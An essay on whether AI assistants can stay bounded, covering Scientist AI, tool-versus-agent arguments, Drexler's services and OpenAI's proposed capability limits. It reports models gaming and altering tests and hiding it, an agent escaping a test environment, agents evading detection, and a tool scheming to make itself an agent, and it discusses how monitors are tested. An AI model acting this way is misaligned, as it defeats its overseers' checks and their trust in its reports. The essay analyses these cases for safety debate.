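Bengio's alternative is Scientist AI, a system that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means of acting in the world), and argue that dangerous agency requires all three. Aguirre would accept limits on how general or intelligent an autonomous system can be, whereas Bengio would let intelligence and generality grow but restrict affordances and remove goals.

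#### How it would work

The first step is to rewrite the training data so that it separates facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The rewritten data records only that the company said so on a certain date, and leaves open whether the product is safe.

A model called the Predictor then learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Given a statement *y* and a context *x*, its estimate *Q*(*y* | *x*) should come close to

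*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*)

This is the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign after seeing the data *D*. The reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and raises or lowers it depending on how well the hypothesis explains the data. For example, a company might call its product safe because it is safe, or because the company is hiding test results. Accident records would help decide between the two. A component called the Explainer proposes such hypotheses, the Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and users can read the chain of reasoning.

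Training must also follow a rule called consequence invariance, which means it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people see its answers. Suppose a system forecasts a run on a bank, and the forecast frightens customers into withdrawing their money. If the system were rewarded for forecasts that came true, it would learn to cause bank runs. The Predictor may estimate the effect of its own forecast, but training does not reward it for that effect. The rule also bars developers from choosing between two versions of the Predictor based on which one led to better results in use.

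Finally, ordinary computer code that people can inspect decides whether to release an answer. People specify a harmful event *H*, and the Predictor estimates how likely it is if the system answers and if it stays silent. The code withholds the answer when

logit *Q*(*H* | answer) − logit *Q*(*H* | silence) ≥ *α*

where logit *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and *α* is a limit set in advance. If answering would raise the chance of *H* from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the left side is about 1.1. With *α* at 0.5, the user would get no answer. The same check can screen an action that another AI system proposes, such as installing a software update.

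#### The safety case of 2026

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published a formal argument that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. A dangerous Predictor is one that would raise the chance of *H* above an acceptable level even with the check in place. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

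*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when untrained Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *C* is the most that training can multiply a group's share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many wrong safety judgements that fit together. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that seriously harms 100 users, each over 100 risky exchanges. The Predictor, acting as a safety check, would have to misjudge all 10,000 exchanges. If it had a 1% chance of misjudging each exchange and the errors were independent, the probability of misjudging them all would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

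Most of that extraordinary figure comes from the independence assumption. A single misconception about depression, for example, could make the Predictor misjudge thousands of exchanges at once. The theorem does not assume independence, but without that assumption nobody knows how small *R* is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute either *R* or *C* directly in practice. They propose training many Predictors from different random starting points and having testers search for dangerous ones among those with similar overall error. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that *R* is small, but the claim could still be false if testers found none.

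The proof also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. Engineers have a lot to do before they can test the whole design, because the paper gives requirements for rewriting the training data but not a finished method. Its claims about accuracy assume ample data and computing power, so it is not yet known how a real Scientist AI would compare with the leading models.

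Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale. LawZero is now working on versions that can act, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

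The Predictor alone would be of little use to someone who wants an assistant to book a flight. Its more immediate use is to check the actions of other AI systems. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to build an early version of this check by fine-tuning an existing leading model. That would be quicker, but the resulting model could retain some of the imitative behavior that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. *AI Safety* treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and controls on what the AI can do.

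### Misuse and concentrated power

People can misuse an AI tool even if it has no goals of its own. *Keep the Future Human* notes that someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A capable AI tool would provide the expertise without needing to be persuaded. Aguirre thinks better versions of current safeguards may prevent this as long as a responsible company controls access. But people can usually remove the safeguards from a model they can download and modify, so he favours strong restrictions on public release.

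Those restrictions would leave the most powerful tools with a few companies and governments. Aguirre recognises the conflict, but argues that the worst concentration of power would come from AGI, because it could replace whole groups of people, and that stopping short of it is the most important protection. He also suggests publicly owned AI developers, payments to people whose data trained the models, public funds that hold shares in AI companies, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

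These measures would spread money more easily than power. Officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, which helps protect people from their governments, much as chemists' reluctance to help terrorists helps protect people from terrorism. A government with enough obedient AI tools would need fewer officials. Limiting AI's autonomy doesn't address this problem, and could make it worse by ensuring that AI always does what the person in charge wants.

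Scientist AI has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could use it to design biological weapons or write propaganda tailored to individual voters. The safety check can block such requests, but only if the people running the system want it to.

### Where a tool becomes an agent

Bengio and colleagues also warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. A short program could do this by listing possible actions, using the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve some goal, carrying out the best one and repeating. The result is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, although the model inside it has no goals. An advantage of Bengio's design is that the goal would be in code that people can read instead of hidden among billions of numbers in a neural network, but this helps only if someone reads the code.

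Aguirre's composite systems present a similar problem. Each component may be safely limited, but the whole is meant to be general and capable, and a few changes could make it autonomous as well. An inspector who examined the components one at a time might approve them all and miss what they do together.

Supporters of Tool AI can reasonably answer that a limit can be useful without a sharp natural boundary. Nothing special happens at 50 kilometres an hour, yet speed limits save lives. But speed limits work because everyone can measure speed, and agency has no comparable measure. A practical rule would probably have to name specific actions, such as spending money or deleting records, that a product may take only with a person's approval.

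## The view that competition turns assistants into autonomous agents

Aguirre and Bengio both ask developers to hold back something customers might pay for. A long-standing objection is that developers who do so will lose to competitors. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, gives two arguments for this view. The economic argument is that a person who has to approve what an AI does becomes the slowest step, so firms that remove that step will outcompete those that keep it. The argument about intelligence is that a system able to choose its own actions, data and experiments will also get better at answering questions, so an AI limited to giving advice will end up giving worse advice than one that can act.

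### The person as the slowest step

People usually want a result, and advice is only a way to get it. As Gwern points out, a driver who asks for directions would rather be at the destination without having driven. An agent can deliver the result, which saves people the time of checking advice and acting on it.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much that time matters. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the other steps take up a growing share of the total. If a task takes a person *H* minutes, an assistant *a* minutes and human review *r* minutes, then

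speed-up = *H* / (*a* + *r*)

Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to write a report on an insurance claim. With an assistant that drafts the report in 1 minute and a person who reviews it in 10, the job takes 11 minutes, which is about 5.5 times as fast. Without the review, it would be 60 times as fast. As long as the review takes 10 minutes, no assistant can make the job more than 6 times as fast.

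| Assistant's time | Speed-up with review | Speed-up without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.5 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 minutes | 3 times | 6 times | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 5.5 times | 60 times | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 5.9 times | 600 times | 101 times |

A firm has little reason to drop the review for the slowest of these assistants, but it could produce a hundred times as much by dropping it for the fastest. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in each decision, the trading program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, while rivals without oversight can. Trading firms therefore keep few people involved, and losses can mount before anyone understands a fault. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in under an hour.

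The table overstates the pressure in slower kinds of work. Dropping the review saves the same 10 minutes per report however fast the assistant is. An office that handles 20 claims a day would save 200 minutes of staff time, which is useful but will not decide whether the office survives. The large ratios matter when a firm can sell the extra output or benefits from being first. A firm can also compromise by reviewing one report in ten. Review then averages 1 minute per report, and the speed-up is 30 times.

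Speed is also only half of the calculation, because reviews catch mistakes. Dropping them pays when

cost of a review > *p* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that a review catches a serious mistake and *L* is what the mistake would cost the firm. If a review costs €10 and catches a serious mistake once in 100 reports, dropping it pays only if such a mistake costs less than €1,000. If the assistant improves until reviews catch one in 10,000, the figure rises to €100,000. A more reliable assistant therefore weakens the case for review even if it is no faster.

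Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a whole economy around this conflict. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly. Agents can then do more and more work that is too expensive to check. Firms deploy them anyway, because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the harm. In the formula above, *L* counts only the firm's own losses. Catalini and colleagues call the present arrangement, in which a person checks the AI, "dynamically unstable". They add that firms that automate junior work will train fewer of the experts they need to check the AI.

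The model depends on checking remaining laborious. In mathematics, checking a formal proof now takes little effort because a program can verify it line by line. Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to check AI in other fields, because both may miss the same errors.

### Human partners in chess

Chess has one of the longest records of people and machines working as partners. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls wondering what would happen if people and computers played together, in "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". He tried it in 1998 against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a computer to consult, and they drew the match 3–3. Players called this advanced chess and later nicknamed the human–computer teams centaurs.

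At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used a chess program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, Gwern writes, the program did most of the playing and the person picked among its suggestions. Strong players were no longer essential, and in 2005 two amateurs skilled with the software won the first of a series of large online tournaments. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* reported the economist Tyler Cowen's view in 2013 that people around 2008 still helped by ruling out unpromising moves, which saved the computer time, and by comparing the advice of different programs.

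Gwern dates the change to about 2007, when teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. The main job left for people was preparing openings before the game.

The change appears to have been more gradual. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 team performances from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers alone, using a stronger program from 2013 as the judge. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the judge's preferred move, but slightly under half of the top places when ranked by average size of error. In those years, people were no longer a large advantage to a team but not yet a clear burden. By 2017 a program playing alone could win a major tournament open to teams, with the best team finishing third.

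Programs now even choose between other programs. In *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), Cowen describes a system that combines up to ten chess AIs with different strategies and switches when one gets stuck. The system beat AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, without a person choosing which AI to use.

In a comment quoted in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), Gwern concluded that the partnership between humans and computers had lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go, and that it was irresponsible to offer it as a model for future work. A reader objected that both games have fixed options and hide nothing from the players. Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess when it suited them. That is a fair complaint about them, but it does not answer the objection. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, whereas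 someone choosing a flat or a treatment may not know what they want until they see the options, and no program can look it up. Chess is a better guide to tasks with a fixed score, such as delivering parcels at the lowest cost.

### Whether acting makes AI more intelligent

Gwern's argument about intelligence starts with the claim that a system can learn from far less data if it chooses the data itself. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it tests random temperatures, it will need roughly 1,000 tests. If it chooses each temperature after seeing the last result, it can start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish in about 10 tests.

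Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of an AI system. A network can choose which parts of a text to concentrate on and how long to compute before answering. During training, a program can pick the most instructive examples or adjust the network's design. A system that acts in the world can also meet situations that are missing from human data. For example, a system trained only on experts' Go games may never see the response to a terrible move, because experts don't play such moves. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and it surpassed those players after playing against itself.

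Later practice largely supports this. Nathan Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture on training language models, explains that developers first gave models tools such as web search to fill gaps in their knowledge. Tool use then became "the central way to push performance". But language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, which does not involve choosing actions, so acting is not the only route to intelligence.

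Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents can match tools at anything. An agent can always decline to act and simply give its answer, so everything a tool can do is also open to an agent. In symbols, if *V* measures performance,

best *V* among agents ≥ best *V* among tools

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible systems, while developers have to train real ones. Gwern accepts that the agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting does not help, and that it must look far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments. The two sides of the inequality could also be equal.

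A larger problem is that *V* leaves out the value of an assistant being unable to act. An agent with access to a bank account might empty it by mistake, or after reading a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, even if it normally leaves the money alone. A careful buyer could therefore prefer an assistant without access, even if both give identical advice.

The proof also supports the case for bounded assistants, because if any agent can work as a tool, a developer can train a system as an agent and sell it as an assistant that asks before it acts. Most of the choices on Gwern's list, such as which examples to study, don't commit the user to any action. The argument is therefore good evidence that developers will train AI to act, but much weaker evidence that customers must let it act unsupervised.

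### How a tool might become an agent

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a planning tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. When someone asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme with that side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

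A commenter replied that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be dangerous. Another objection was that Google Maps, asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give the route to Timbuktu. But Google Maps considers only routes, while Armstrong's tool considers every means to an end, including itself. Critics also complained that he had not defined when a tool becomes an agent. Armstrong conceded that the distinction is unclear in intermediate cases, and that he had shown only a toy case and much more work was needed to establish its relevance to real systems.

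A milder version of this view involves no scheming. If a user asks a chatbot how to keep up with an overflowing inbox, the chatbot might sensibly recommend giving an AI agent access to it, and the user might sensibly agree. One commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Armstrong's argument does not answer this worry, which is probably more realistic than scheming.

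Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that training can produce agents even when nobody asks for them. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Their *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, whether or not it has feelings. On this account, training a system to finish long, difficult tasks rewards that behaviour.

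Their examples include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers or altering the tests, and users reported that it hid the cheating. These cases show models pursuing success at an assigned task by means their developers did not intend, but not a model with an aim of its own that carries over from one task to the next, which is what would make an assistant impossible to bound.

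### Many limited services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that AI need not be either a weak tool or a powerful agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes very capable AI as a collection of services. An AI service delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time, according to LessWrong. Translating a contract by Friday within a budget would be a service, but making a company as rich as possible would not.

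Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this to the way people build spacecraft. In his proposal, several AI models propose competing plans and criticise one another's. People choose a plan with advice from other AI systems. Specialised systems carry out its parts, each with limited authority and money, while others monitor the results. Because a service succeeds by finishing its assignment cheaply, it has no reason to gather power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to become driven as they become more capable, whereas Drexler thinks their drive depends on how people set the task.

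This answers the argument about intelligence well, since each service can be as capable as anyone likes. It answers the economic argument less well, because people still choose the plans and can be as slow as the reviewer in the insurance office. Drexler expects AI to get around bottlenecks by replacing whole processes and bypassing inflexible organisations, and nothing in his scheme prevents a hurried firm from treating its own decision-makers as bottlenecks.

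### Law and liability

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". In aviation, a rule has held against this pressure for a long time. Regulators require two pilots on large passenger aircraft, although the autopilot does most of the flying. Gwern doubts that human pilots still make flying safer overall, given how many accidents involve human error. But no airline can gain an edge by removing them, because the rule applies to all airlines.

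Catalini and colleagues recommend having courts make firms pay for all the harm their agents do, which would raise *L* and make more reviews worth their cost. They also expect companies to start insuring the results of autonomous AI, which could have the opposite effect. If insurance against an agent's mistakes costs less than human review, a firm can buy the policy and dismiss the reviewer. Liability therefore keeps a person in the decision only while that person reduces losses by more than they cost, unless the law also requires a human signature.

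### The products of 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares were right that companies would build agents because customers and investors wanted them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google promoted agents at their 2025 conferences. By the end of that year, Staufer and colleagues had found widely used products at every level of autonomy.

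Most businesses were more cautious than the advertising suggested. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in use or on trial between April and November 2025. Of these agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control. Even systems for outside customers typically supported experts, who made the final check. Participants came largely from the researchers' professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for agents in general.

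The survey also weakens the comparison with high-frequency trading. About two-thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set time limit. Many worked in the background, for instance preparing requests for insurers to approve a patient's treatment. Waiting for a person rarely loses a customer in such work, though the person's time still costs money.

These businesses chose narrow workflows mainly because agents were unreliable. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without error about 60% of the time, and 100 steps less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would complete 100 steps about 90% of the time, and a ten-step limit would be hard to justify. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) likewise attributes the caution of 2025 to gaps in models' abilities. Models can now finish tasks that take a person a week,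 so a survey today might well find longer runs.

Drexler's predictions were partly right. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits him with foreseeing before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services. Developers now combine many models and programs in one product. But Drexler had expected specialised systems, and a few general models ended up providing most of the services. In 2023 he acknowledged that this might make general agents easier to build than he had thought.

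Gwern's economic prediction has come true fastest where a program can check the result. Nobody could have approved each step that the agents took to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The stronger prediction, that people become a net liability as they did in chess, has not come true in ordinary work. Software firms, for instance, still employ engineers even where AI writes nearly all the code.

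## The view that people can direct AI far more capable than an assistant

The leading AI companies plan to go beyond bounded assistants. They already sell agents, and several are working towards superintelligence. Their leaders say people can stay in charge as long as developers train AI systems to accept direction and supervise them well. If the leaders are right, the competitive pressure Gwern describes is less of a threat, because an agent could be very capable and still do as people tell it.

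### How people would direct it

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, an undated statement of principles, describes several layers of control. Society sets broad bounds on what AI may do, and developers train models to follow explicit policies. People monitor the systems in use and must be able to intervene or switch off capabilities. Because nobody can read everything a very capable system produces, AI also helps with supervision. OpenAI says it has shown that AI-written criticism helps people notice flaws.

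Suppose an AI system redesigns a city's bus network. A second system could search the plan for problems and report that one district would lose its only night bus. Officials would not need to follow the calculations behind the timetable to decide whether to accept that loss.

OpenAI says intelligence can help to align superintelligence, but adds that this is "not yet proven". It plans to use what it learns from each system to control the next. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, doubts that AI can remain a "mere tool". He expects many current trends in its behaviour to reverse, perhaps suddenly, once it is capable enough. If they do, experience with today's models could mislead developers about later ones. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive.

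OpenAI also suggests that it might keep a risky model to itself and release only the tools the model develops. The public would then have bounded assistants, but only a few people would control the most powerful systems, as under Aguirre's restrictions on public release.

A spokesperson quoted in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) said that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. If the training works, Claude would let people correct it or shut it down even when it could stop them. Unlike withholding tools from an AI, this training has to work on a system that already has the means to do harm.

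Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control depends not only on training but also on how well developers can look inside a model and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, though more slowly, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, but grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. That is weak evidence that people can direct far more capable AI, because they can still follow a good deal of what today's systems do.

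Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced the company's version, "humanist superintelligence", in November 2025. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* describes it as advanced AI built to serve people, with safety guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI would both agree with that purpose.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, accepts that training and supervision may not be enough. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that human control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

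They propose two principles for all the leading developers. The first limits how far superintelligence may exceed people, though this limit could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second requires developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their statement that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

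The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. A developer might, for example, plant harmful actions among a model's ordinary work and measure what share the monitors catch. If that share fell from 99% to 80% as the model improved, the developer would have to improve its monitoring before going further. This threshold may be close. In September, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the poor monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model was alarming.

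OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Anthropic has since announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next generation of models. Both companies chose to slow down, but for short periods and on terms they set themselves.

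#### Perplexity

To measure how capable a model is, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word, gives every possible word a probability. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, then

perplexity = 1 / (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

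Suppose a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Predicting text well can take a lot of understanding. For instance, a model has to follow a proof's argument to reliably predict its next line. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict huge amounts of data, so progress in prediction is central to progress in AI. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, also reflects gains from more efficient training, which a limit on computing power would miss.

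Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a shared limit. Models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 100. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity on that word is 100. The second splits it into two tokens, so its perplexity is the square root of 100, or 10. The second model appears far better, although both predicted the word equally well. Developers would have to agree on a common unit and text before they could compare scores.

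Perplexity also reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over that period, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A perplexity limit set in 2023 would therefore have missed most of the change from chatbots to agents. The measure has been more informative since GPT-5.3, when the first stage began to improve quickly again.

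A perplexity score also doesn't measure how far a model's capabilities exceed people's, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Developers would have to find out by testing each new model after they had built it.

#### No number, enforcer or timetable

Constantin notes that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that did not. It also has no timetable. Faisal adds that it does not mention governments, whereas Amodei published proposals for legislation on the same day. OpenAI does not oppose a role for governments, since Altman had asked the UN Security Council in September for shared national standards.

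Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a duty to prove that monitoring works could stop a dangerous model if an independent body judged the proof. Without such a body, companies that want to continue would decide when their own safeguards were sufficient, and Downes would probably be right.

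### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November, a few days before OpenAI's statement, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. People who hold this view often point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that AI drives more safely than they do.

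Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February 2026 Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

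Rival executives had been objecting to such ideas without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

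Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes, even where it could govern more efficiently. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that he called the first "a terrible idea" and his view of the second "mixed". For example, companies might need to slow automation to give workers time to adapt, or limit how independently AI builds the next AI.

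Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei also accused some rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing what they build, and Suleyman agreed. The complaint is reasonable. Altman also calls a gradual handover a "terrible idea", yet OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells agents that do more and more work alone. Anthropic's practice is open to the same question, since Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September and is speeding up work on its successor.

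The distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a taxi ride but much less clear for a hospital that lets AI decide which patients to admit first. Each admission is a task, but how to weigh a patient's age against the urgency of the case is a question of policy, and if nobody at the hospital has answered it, the AI in effect makes the policy. Enough such tasks could move a great deal of public decision-making to AI without a vote. Castro quotes a similar fear from Yuval Noah Harari, that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

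The self-driving argument applies to fewer cases than its supporters suggest. It works for cars because there are millions of journeys, anyone can count the crashes, and everyone wants fewer of them. There is no comparable measure of how well an economy distributes its resources, because people disagree about what a good result would be.

### AI that people cannot understand

Altman and Brockman concede that even if developers aligned AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that AI's makers already admit they can't fully control their systems because they don't fully understand them.

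A perfectly well-meaning AI system could redesign a country's electricity grid in a way no engineer can follow. Engineers who approved the design would be taking it on trust, while those who rejected it might be giving up cheaper and more reliable power for no reason they could explain. They could still say no, but they would have no good basis for deciding when to. Once the grid depended on the AI to run, switching off the AI could black out the country.

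One reply is that people already direct experts whose work they cannot check. Patients agree to operations they could not perform or assess, and ministers commission dams without knowing how to calculate the load on the concrete. Both can still choose the goal, ask for a second opinion and dismiss the expert.

The comparison with a human expert works well for tasks that people repeat often and whose results they can see. Suppose an expert has done a job *n* times without a serious failure. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of that record would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*. After 300 operations without a serious failure, a patient can be fairly confident that the surgeon's rate of serious failure is below 1%. AI can be tested more thoroughly than a surgeon, because developers can run thousands of copies of a system through test cases and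 study its internal workings.

Track records are much less useful for rare decisions with irreversible consequences. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 decisions would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and there may be no realistic way to rehearse decisions such as those about a country's nuclear forces. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. The agents Bengio describes, which cheated on tasks and tried to avoid detection, are a reason to doubt that assumption.

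The comparison also leaves out how much of the checking other experts do. A patient can trust a surgeon partly because other surgeons train newcomers, review deaths and testify in court. They can do this because they understand the work about as well as the surgeon they are judging. No human would understand a superintelligence's work that well. Other AI systems could do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that two AI systems may miss the same errors.

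Unlike a surgeon, an AI system also has no licence or career to lose. Copies of the system could make the same mistake at once in every hospital that uses it, whereas a surgeon can treat only one patient at a time.

The arrangement sometimes fails even with human experts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many bank directors approved investments in mortgage securities whose risks they did not understand. But regulators and other bankers could at least work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

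The experience of directing experts therefore supports using AI that is well beyond its user's understanding, as long as someone else can judge the work and act on that judgement. A tenant could rely on an AI legal assistant that knows far more law than the tenant does, because a lawyer could review its advice. For AI beyond everyone's understanding, people would have to rely on other AI to judge the work, a method OpenAI itself still describes as "not yet proven".

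## Whether an assistant can be both useful and bounded

People can understand what a very capable model does for them even if they cannot follow how it works. A user can easily judge an €80 payment to a plumber, for example, without knowing how the software arrived at it. A bounded assistant therefore keeps its actions few and simple enough for its user to follow. It is difficult to do this without making the assistant useless.

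### What an assistant needs and what it can do without

A bounded assistant has to understand instructions, including incomplete ones. "Move my dentist appointment to next week" leaves out the day, so a good assistant would check the calendar before suggesting one. It has to recognise when it is unsure and ask, for example when the address book lists two dentists. It also has to explain options clearly enough for the user to choose between them, for example by pointing out that the cheaper insurance policy excludes floods.

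It is hard for an assistant to know when to ask its user, since constant questions are a nuisance but an assistant that never asks ends up making the user's decisions. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably detect that a choice depends on its user's preferences.

Other abilities are ones a bounded assistant should lack, or that its designers should deny it.

| Ability to withhold | Danger | What the user loses |
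|---|---|---|
| Carrying out long plans unsupervised | An early mistake can spread through many later steps | Often a lot of time |
| Giving itself new permissions, money or computing power | The other limits stop working | A little time, since the user has to grant access |
| Copying itself | Copies could keep running after the user stops the original | Almost nothing |
| Covert persuasion | The user's decisions are no longer really the user's | Nothing |

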